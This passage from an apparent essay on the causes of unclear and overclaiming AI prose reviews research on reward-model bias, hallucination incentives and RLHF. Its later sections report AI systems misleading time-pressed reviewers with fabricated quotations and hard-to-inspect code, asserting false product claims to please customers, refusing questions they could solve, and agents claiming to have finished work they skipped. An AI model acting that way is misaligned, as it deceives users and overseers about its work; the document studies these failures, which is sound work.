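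Their test suited the base models, though, because those models learned to continue text. Mahapatra's prompts were bare instructions, and a base model may continue an instruction instead of following it. So base models can write like people when they have a page of human prose to continue, but this is weaker evidence of how they would write a report on request.

Mahapatra changed text prediction directly in one experiment, training four small models with different rewards for spreading probability over many words. Without the reward, the average ratio was 0.63. The strongest reward raised it to 0.78, which is closer to the corpus, but prediction loss on new text rose from 5.6 to 9.6 bits per token. A much weaker reward raised the ratio to 0.96 with a loss of 5.7 bits. The prediction stage can therefore affect these counts, but a model can also get closer to the corpus counts while becoming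 far worse at predicting text.

In the models Conklin and colleagues checked, post-training could add information about which answers people prefer while barely changing how much the models compressed their input. This is consistent with the style arising after the models learned to predict text.

None of this shows that base models write clearly. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 models on 236 expert-written questions about language and literature. Base models showed little of the skill being tested. Their post-trained counterparts showed much more, though even the strongest had trouble with ambiguity and reference. The question-and-answer format puts base models at a disadvantage, but the result still suggests that human-like style shouldn't be taken as a sign that a model can tell what a reader will understand.

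### Copying prose that was already unclear

A rival explanation is that models copy the style of the text they are trained on. Plenty of technical writing is hard to follow. Engineers write bug reports and notes for colleagues who already know what "the R2 path" is, and a model is trained on those notes without that background knowledge. It could learn to write the same way, even for readers who aren't colleagues.

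This accounts for unexplained labels much better than lossy compression does. It also fits the finding that base models follow human habits closely, since a good imitator of human prose should pick up its faults and its strengths. Mahapatra gives a version of this explanation for the chatbot style, in which a request to explain something leads the model to imitate the formal, explanatory part of its training data, with its headings and lists.

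But the training data also contains good textbooks and patient explanations, so imitation explains unclear prose only if there is some reason the model copies the unclear documents instead. Copying human prose also can't explain why a model uses a word 155 times as often as people do. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that the tuning introduced such preferences and that the choice of training texts doesn't fully explain them.

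Recent training data makes the question harder to settle because it includes text from earlier chatbots. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page by the essayist Gwern, points out that even models without RLHF end up imitating ChatGPT because so much of its output is online. A base model trained in 2026 could therefore have a chatbot's habits before its own post-training begins, and comparing it with its tuned version would then understate the effect of post-training.

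An experiment could separate loss of detail from imitation by varying them independently. Velasco and Roque (2025) ran half of this experiment in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*. They had a language model simplify two billion tokens of educational web pages, then trained small models from scratch on either the original or the simplified text. The models did about equally well on language tasks after fine-tuning, but Velasco and Roque didn't test how clearly the models wrote. The simplification also removed some content, including, in one example, the detail that the writer was sitting in an office.

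A fuller version could adapt the invented biographies of Zucchet and colleagues, with software components in place of people. Each component would have a few facts that no model could guess, such as the largest file it can handle. One set of documents would state the fact plainly, as in "Kestrel stops if a file is larger than 40 megabytes." Another would state it as a hurried colleague might, as in "Kestrel trips the guard past 40." A glossary elsewhere in the data would explain the guard and the unit, so both sets would contain the same information. Within each set, some facts would appear once and others hundreds of times.

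The researchers would train a model from scratch on each set, ask both models to describe the components for a newcomer, and check whether readers could recover the facts. If the cause is lossy compression, both models' descriptions should be vague or wrong mainly for components that appeared once, and a larger model should do better. If the cause is imitation, the model trained on the hurried notes should write unclearly even about components that appeared hundreds of times, while the other should write plainly about everything it learned.

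The researchers could then put the facts in the prompt and ask again. That should fix vagueness caused by forgetting, but a model that had learned to write like the hurried colleague would probably still write that Kestrel trips the guard past 40.

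## Rewards for prose that sounds expert

The comparisons between base and tuned models suggest that much of the chatbot style appears during post-training, but they don't show which part causes it. One possible cause is the reward model. If it gives higher scores to prose that sounds expert, reinforcement learning will train the language model to write more of it, whether or not readers want it.

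Suppose the engineer's manager asks why the database import is slow. "The import spends most of its time waiting for the disk" and "Ingestion throughput is I/O-bound by storage-layer latency" mean roughly the same thing. The engineer could follow either, but the manager may understand only the first. A reward model that scores the second answer higher for its vocabulary would push a language model towards answers the manager can't use.

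### Answers that differ in one feature

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so a higher score for an answer with more technical vocabulary wouldn't prove that the vocabulary caused it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness (many broad statements instead of a few specific ones), using 100 questions for each.

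One question was about the health benefits of exercise. The plain answer was that exercise helps people keep a healthy blood pressure and weight. The jargon version was that "physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". A vague answer was that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", which is too general to dispute or use.

To make a jargon pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add technical terms, then rewrote that version to remove them. The test compared the two rewrites, so any side effect of rewriting should have appeared in both. The match isn't perfect, because the jargon version of the exercise answer mentions "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat, while the plain version doesn't explain how exercise affects weight.

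For question $x_i$, let $y_i$ be the answer without the feature and $y_i'$ the answer with it. *Skew* is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the reward model gives the answer with the feature a higher score:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i') > r(x_i, y_i)\big]$$

Three people also judged each pair. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most of them chose the answer with the feature, and 0 otherwise. *Miscalibration* is then the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority chose different answers:

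$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i') > r(x_i, y_i)\big] - h_i\,\Big|$$

"Disagreement" is a better name for this measure, which has nothing to do with how confident a model is. Skew alone could hide disagreement between people and the reward model. If people choose the jargon version only in the first of four pairs, and the reward model chooses it only in the second, both have a skew of 25%, but they disagree on half of the pairs.

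Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection of preference pairs called Skywork. On average, the models scored the jargon version higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. The models' rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the jargon pairs. The same was true of the vagueness pairs, where the models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time.

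A coin toss would also produce 50% disagreement, so the reward models' scores were almost useless for predicting which answer people wanted on these pairs. The models chose the plain version slightly more often than the jargon one, so they didn't consistently prefer jargon, but they failed to penalise jargon that people clearly disliked.

The human votes were noisy too. Judging from the paper's agreement figures, all three raters agreed on only about a third of the jargon pairs, so even an excellent reward model would sometimes have disagreed with the majority. For vagueness, the raters agreed more often, but all three were the paper's own authors, because the questions required knowledge of their research field.

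The reward models chose the answer with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. But the reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed from people most on length and vagueness, so replacing the reward model with an LLM judge might not solve the problem.

### Crediting the wrong feature

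Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen on these pairs was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. For a feature that is simply present or absent, these correlations would mean that the reward model chose the answer with the feature about 68% of the time and people chose it about 44% of the time. The averages combine features that people liked, such as lists, with ones they disliked, such as jargon.

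The reward models' training data may partly explain this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, it won 65.5% of the time.

People may have preferred the answers with jargon in those comparisons for another reason, such as correctness. Suppose one answer correctly attributes a slow import to the disk and uses the term "I/O-bound", while the other wrongly attributes it to the network in plain words. People would choose the first because it is right. A reward model could learn to predict that choice by recognising either correct diagnoses or technical terms. The terms are easier to recognise because doing so doesn't require knowing anything about imports.

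*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the general problem with the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student wanted small classes, and wouldn't consider that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. The Bradley–Terry model, however, treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

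The two answers in each test pair had much the same content, so jargon was no longer a sign of a better diagnosis. People had little reason to choose the answer with more jargon, but a reward model that had learned to give technical terms credit would still have scored that answer higher.

Machine learning can also exaggerate a pattern in the training data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a study in which image classifiers associated activities with men or women more strongly than their training pictures did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the raters' behaviour may also have changed, because a feature is more noticeable when little else differs between two answers. Some of the gap between +0.36 and −0.12 could therefore come from raters who tolerated jargon in ordinary answers but objected to it when it stood out.

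### How a small preference grows

A win rate of 54.4% is close to even, so it may seem too small to matter. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a difference in score of

$$\delta = \ln\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18$$

Suppose that jargon adds $\delta$ to an answer's score and that answers with and without it otherwise have the same scores. Since the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, every jargon answer gains an extra factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $p$ is the share of answers that contained jargon before training and $p^*$ is the share afterwards, then

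$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 0.05$ and $p = 20\%$, both invented for this example, the factor is $e^{0.1765/0.05} \approx 34$, using the unrounded gap. The odds of jargon start at 0.25 and rise to about 8.5, so the model uses jargon in about 90% of its answers, although people's choices were nearly even.

The result depends heavily on $\beta$. The final share would be 59% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 23% with $\beta = 1$. The result also depends on the 54.4%, which comes from the pairs in a 2,500-pair sample whose two answers differed in jargon. If there were only 400 such pairs, a margin this small could be due to chance.

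The reward models in the study also scored the jargon version higher in slightly less than half of the test pairs, so jargon does not always raise the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, in general, a feature becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the starting model's answers with the feature than among those without it. If the penalty is strong (large $\beta$), this is nearly the same as comparing average scores. If it is weak, a few answers with very high scores can dominate the average of $e^{r/\beta}$.

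This means that jargon could spread even if it usually lowers the score. Suppose every plain answer scores 0, while 90% of jargon answers score −0.1 and the other 10% score 0.5. A reward model with these invented scores would rate the plain answer higher in nine pairs out of ten. With $\beta = 1$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is 0.98 for jargon answers and 1 for plain ones, so jargon becomes slightly rarer. With $\beta = 0.05$, the high-scoring tenth raises the jargon average to about 2,200, and nearly every answer ends up with jargon.

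Shapira and colleagues tested their account on agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. Both changes were in the direction they had predicted, though nobody has run the same test for jargon.

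Because the formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, a kind of answer that model never writes keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. The reward model can make an existing habit more common, but the habit must come from elsewhere, such as the documents the language model learned from.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with added training pairs. They took pairs from Skywork in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include it. The original winner remained the winner. A reward model trained on such pairs learns that adding jargon to the worse answer doesn't make it the better one. They used only 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, and for jargon and lists they also mixed in some ordinary conversations.

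Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement was uneven:

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
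| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Reward models' disagreement with people clearly fell for jargon and vagueness. The changes for the other features could be chance. Disagreement may have increased for lists, plausibly because people's preference for lists had been about as strong as the reward models', and the added pairs weakened the reward models' preference.

When the researchers combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models chose the answer with jargon in just over 23% of the test pairs, close to the 20.9% for people. They still chose the vague answer 38.5% of the time. The repair barely affected their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. But Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a language model with the repaired reward models, so their results don't show whether doing so would make its writing clearer.

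### Newer reward models

No study from 2026 repeats the jargon test exactly. The closest is *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests twelve biases, including one for "concreteness". That bias covers complex terminology but also specific details such as numbers, and a reader may have good reasons to want the numbers.

Length and formatting have received more attention. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type can also raise a reward model's score. In *BiasReducer* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues tested five reward models on 1,000 real pairs of answers in which people had chosen the shorter answer, which had no more formatting than the other. The reward models agreed with people on 20% to 51% of the pairs. One of the five, which Bharadwaj and colleagues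 had also studied, agreed on 36%.

Those pairs make the reward models look worse than they would on ordinary ones. Longer answers are often better, so a reward model that favours them will be right on many pairs that this test leaves out. The test also includes some pairs where a rater chose the shorter answer by mistake. The results still show that the reward models had trouble recognising when a short answer was good enough.

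Liu and colleagues compared two repairs. Retraining on counterexamples raised the shared model's agreement with people from 36.2% to 38.9%. Their own method finds the internal pattern that varies with a feature such as length and gives it less weight in the final score. This raised agreement to 43.6%, still below the 50% expected by chance. They also trained language models with one of the edited reward models. According to an LLM judge, those models produced less needless text than ones trained with the original scores, and their answers were about as good. This is direct evidence that a reward model's bias can affect the writing of language models trained with it.

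Some newer reward models are instead biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a longer version of the correct answer. Several recent models from the Skywork and Allen Institute families chose the correct answer less often when it was the longer version. Their developers had selected training data to remove a bias towards long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. In technical writing, this bias could discourage a language model from explaining its terms.

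LLM judges vary as well. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favoured padded answers, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude tended to favour shorter ones. All of them favoured the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. A developer's choice of judge may therefore affect whether a model trained on that judge's scores pads its reports.

### How the goblins spread

A reward can also affect writing well outside the task where a developer applied it. ChatGPT's odd metaphors about gremlins are the best-documented case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces them to the training of a single optional personality.

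After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words became more common still with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then noticed that many of them came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked the model to be playful. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high as in all other responses:

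$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

The instructions alone could explain some of this, because a model told to be playful will use more playful words. So OpenAI compared answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers that mentioned the creatures. Nobody had meant to reward the creatures, which appeared as part of the playful style.

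The trainers applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of goblins and the other creatures rose under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, and the training did not confine the change to Nerdy answers.

OpenAI also describes how the habit can return in later models. Developers reuse some of a model's answers from reinforcement learning as examples for fine-tuning. If those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to write about goblins by predicting text, even if nobody rewards it for doing so any more. OpenAI found many examples that mention goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

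OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company also added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the creatures. The timing, the scores and the fine-tuning data fit OpenAI's account, but the company hasn't published the strongest test, a comparison with a model trained without the reward.

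The word "goblin" is easy to notice and search for in a report about a database, but increasing use of words like "robust" or "latency" would be much harder to find because engineers have legitimate uses for both. The same loop could therefore spread jargon for a long time before anyone noticed.

### "Rather than" in research papers

People outside the AI companies can't inspect most of the rewards, but they can look for a writing habit in public preference data. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this for *antithesis*, stating a claim by contrasting it with something else. They focused on the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language.

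The phrase appeared 0.13 times per thousand words in papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026. The researchers also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. GPT-4o used the phrase no more often than it appeared in the 2019 papers. GPT-6 Sol used it about twice per thousand words, and recent Claude models used it in nearly every paper.

A contrast such as "The import waits for the disk rather than the network" would help an engineer who had been about to replace a network cable. But if nobody had suspected the network, mentioning it would only make the reader wonder why it was there. Two of the researchers judged a sample of contrasts without knowing which papers they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 contrasts annoying. Of the randomly sampled 2026 contrasts, one researcher found 11.5% annoying and the other 8.3%, but they rarely agreed on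 which ones.

The preference data offers a partial explanation. After adjusting for length, Zamaraeva and colleagues calculated how much the phrase changed an answer's odds of winning:

| Preference data | Who chose the answers | Odds ratio for "rather than" |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 1.37 would turn an even contest into a 58% chance of winning. The phrase "rather than" may not have caused the higher odds, since better answers could use it more for other reasons. So the researchers also deleted the "rather than" clause from sentences in the papers. Four reward models from the newer Skywork series scored the original higher in 76 to 89% of cases. Most of that advantage came from the extra text. When another clause of the same length replaced the "rather than" clause,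 the original still scored higher in 67 to 71% of cases, but the two clauses also differed in meaning.

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the habit is a side effect of having raters compare answers one pair at a time. A single "rather than" can make an answer look careful, and a rater who sees it once has no reason to object. The repetition bothers someone who reads it forty times in a paper, but that reader isn't the one comparing answers. The same could be true of technical terms, since each may be tolerable even when a page full of them is exhausting.

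Preference training doesn't always produce the habit. The researchers had the open model Tülu 3 write papers at three stages of its training: after fine-tuning, after preference training, and after a last round of reinforcement learning. The phrase was uncommon at every stage, and the final model used it no more often than the fine-tuned one. This is a weak test, because the model used the phrase in fewer than a fifth of its papers and its preference data favoured the phrase only slightly.

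### Raters or reward models?

Where training on human choices encourages heavy jargon, the evidence points more to the reward models than to the raters. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study rejected jargon in about four pairs out of five. The reward models' scores didn't reflect this preference, even on pairs where plain wording was the main difference. Adding a few hundred pairs to the training data corrected much of this, which suggests that the original data hadn't taught the models to separate jargon from the qualities that came with it.

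The raters who labeled the training data may still have contributed to the preference for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected people with near-perfect approval ratings, let each judge no more than three pairs per study, and required a written reason for every choice. Someone working through hundreds of long answers may be more easily impressed by technical terms. This could partly explain the 54.4% win rate for jargon in the training data, but the answers with jargon may also have been better for other reasons. Not all of the Skywork data came from people choosing between ordinary answers, since one of its sources, OffsetBias, consists of examples that researchers built with deliberate errors.

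Juzek and Ward (2025) provide better evidence that raters can start a habit in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They compared the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model and listed the words the tuned version used more. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. They then generated many short scientific abstracts from the same notes and paired abstracts that used many of these words with abstracts of similar length that used few. They recruited raters from Africa and Southeast Asia because AI companies often hire such workers from the Global South.

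Across 4,039 ratings, people chose the abstract with more of the words the tuned model favours 52.4% of the time. This preference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It corresponds to a score gap of about 0.10, which would raise a habit from 20% of answers to 63% under the same invented inputs as before. However, the words were ones like "nuanced", which most readers understand, and the abstracts in a pair could also differ in other ways.

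Raters seem partly responsible for lists, "rather than" and a few fashionable words, all of which people chose more often than not. They are much less responsible for the heavy jargon in the exercise answer. Raters can also misjudge whether an answer is correct, which is a separate problem from their taste in wording.

Even a reward model that predicted its raters' choices perfectly could favour prose that doesn't suit a particular reader. The raters who disliked "hemodynamic homeostasis" were members of the public reading about exercise, and a cardiologist might have chosen differently. The engineer would probably accept "I/O-bound" and her manager might not, but a reward model gives the answer the same score for both unless the prompt specifies the reader.

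## Rewards for confident and convincing answers

Graders often can't tell whether an answer is right, so their preferences in wording have more influence on the score, or they give an honest "I don't know" the same score as a mistake. Either problem can cause training to encourage overclaiming, even though everyone involved wants accurate answers.

### Errors that follow from text prediction

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. They call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*, and argue that training a model to predict text would produce some of them even if every training document were accurate.

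A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If the training data never mentions the birthday, the best prediction spreads the probability over all 365 dates. A model that generates text from those probabilities will state a definite date and be wrong 364 times out of 365. It could avoid the error by writing "I don't know", but documents rarely say that where a birthday belongs, so a model that did would be worse at predicting their text.

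The argument also gives a rough minimum rate for these errors. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in a large collection of documents appear exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of the birthdays in further documents of the same kind will not appear in the collection. A base model trained on the collection can only guess those, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved a simpler version, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

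The general result compares writing statements with sorting them. Mix true statements with an equal number of random plausible falsehoods, and let the model call a statement true whenever it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly. $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of possible true statements, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible false ones. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones, $\delta$ is near zero, and the model sorts 10% of statements wrongly, then at least about 20% of what it writes will be false.

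The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as true and how often those statements occur. Text prediction keeps this gap small, because a model that gave those statements too much probability could lower its loss by giving them less. A base model that never made errors would therefore have to be badly calibrated.

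Post-training can break this link, for example by teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reports that GPT-5 produces significantly fewer hallucinations but still produces some.

Post-training can also damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the base version of GPT-4 gave answers probabilities that closely matched how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning, the match was worse. This comparison covers one model from 2023, so it doesn't show how well calibrated today's models are.

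Good calibration on such a test wouldn't guarantee honest wording, either. In *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical essay without experiments, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", a reader can't tell these answers from ones that are almost certain.

### What a guess is worth

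Suppose the engineer asks which version of a library introduced a bug, and the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing then earns an average of

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$$

while "I don't know" earns nothing. Over a hundred such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 30 points and an honest one would score 0, although the first has told the engineer something false about 70 times.

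Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper prints 2 at this point, but its formula gives 3.) The same guess now earns an average of

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

so the model does better by saying that it doesn't know. In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being right beats "I don't know" exactly when

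$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > t$$

The instructions would state the threshold, so that a model could guess freely in a quiz and hold back in a medical question.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Developers compete on these benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems often uses the same right-or-wrong score as its reward, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

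Kalai and colleagues support this argument about incentives with proofs and a survey of benchmarks. Training experiments came later. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with one reward for a right answer and another for "I don't know". The model's answers were right about 70% of the time, so answering brought a higher average reward only if the reward for "I don't know" was less than about 70% of the reward for a right answer. When it was clearly above that level, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the questions and refusing many that it could have solved.

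The scheme also allows only three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know"), but a technical report contains dozens of claims, and some may need a qualified answer such as "probably version 4.2, but I haven't reproduced the bug". Right-or-wrong grading gives that answer the same reward as "version 4.2" alone, so the model gains nothing by including the doubt.

### Convincing people who are short of time

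A guess earns a reward when it happens to be right, and a wrong answer can earn one if the grader believes it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experiment to test this on real people under ordinary RLHF. Its models had about seven billion parameters and are now long out of date, but the design is still worth knowing.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. In the programming task, experienced Python users had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

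Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built for this task and once with a general one built from votes on a public chatbot site. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after RLHF |
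|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three. People approved more answers mainly because they got worse at spotting the wrong ones. They were still trying, since they spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests.

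Both versions of the reading model made up quotations, but the invented evidence was more convincing after training. Before training, the quotations were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to journals, which led one reader to approve the wrong answer.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. People who couldn't follow the code tested it instead, and the programs passed their tests. The reward didn't measure readability, so it neither favored nor penalized code that was hard to inspect. That code happened to hide the mistakes, which made a false claim of success harder to catch.

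When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The study's main limits are that reviewers had short deadlines and gave only yes-or-no verdicts. Reviewers given an afternoon might have caught many of the errors.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, later found that LLM judges make a similar mistake with agents, taking a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done. However, Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF reduced some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise and reject many of these without doing research.

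### Indifference to truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard to whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. The paper sorts bullshit from language models into four main categories, shown here with examples from the engineer's import.

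| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent wording without substance | "The import now offers a modern, resilient data experience." |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | "This approach may improve speed in some cases." |
| Paltering | True statements that leave a false impression | "All forty small files loaded without losing a record." |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | "The import can no longer lose records." |

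The third example is *paltering* if the model also tried ten large files and lost records from six. What it says about the small files is true, but the engineer will conclude that the import works. In an example from the paper, an assistant tells an investor that a fund has historically had strong returns but leaves out the high risks.

Empty rhetoric and weasel words often make text unclear, while paltering and unverified claims are forms of overclaiming that can be perfectly clear.

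To measure indifference itself, Liang and colleagues compare what a model asserts with how likely it rates the same statement when asked a multiple-choice question. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the statement being true, and let $y$ be 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model rates five statements as 90% likely and five as 10% likely. If it asserts only the likely ones, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts all five likely statements and three of the unlikely ones, both the correlation and the index are 0.5. A model that consistently asserted the opposite of what it rated likely would have a correlation of −1 and an index of 0, the same as an honest one, because a consistent liar isn't indifferent to truth.

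The main experiment involved an online shop where customers saw only prices, while an assistant based on a small Llama 3 model had further information about each product. The assistant was tested before and after RLHF that trained it for the customer's immediate satisfaction. When it had no information on whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

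The training didn't seem to confuse the model about the products, because its multiple-choice answers still tracked the information much better than its statements to customers did. Liang and colleagues therefore describe the change as a loss of commitment to reporting the truth. They also report more paltering (misleading people with true statements) after RLHF.

The experiment tested training that rewards customer satisfaction when customers can't check what they are told. That is a harsher test than most post-training, which also uses problems with known answers. The four categories are also hard to apply. A language model did the labelling, and it usually agreed with the majority of human raters, but the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

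### Agents that report work they haven't done

Someone who gives an agent a task may see only its report of the work, much like the customer who sees only the price. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, the models would skip parts, usually the harder ones, and say they had finished. In their reports they listed everything they had done, sometimes with tick marks, and played down or left out the rest. When Greenblatt asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

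This is one user's experience with unusually difficult tasks in long unsupervised runs, and Greenblatt says ordinary programming would probably show less of it. He found Opus 4.6 better than 4.5. He suspects that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for appearing to succeed, but for many of his examples he can't be sure how much of the problem is simply a lack of ability.

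*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' accounts of failed delegation. In 679 of them, about a tenth, an agent misreported its own actions. One agent said it had updated fifteen files when it had missed one. These accounts are complaints, so they can't show how often agents do this.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured overclaiming in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026). They gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems, and asked them to report what each review had covered. All the files would have fitted in every model's context. The researchers then searched the record of each run for files the agent had never opened. They generously counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

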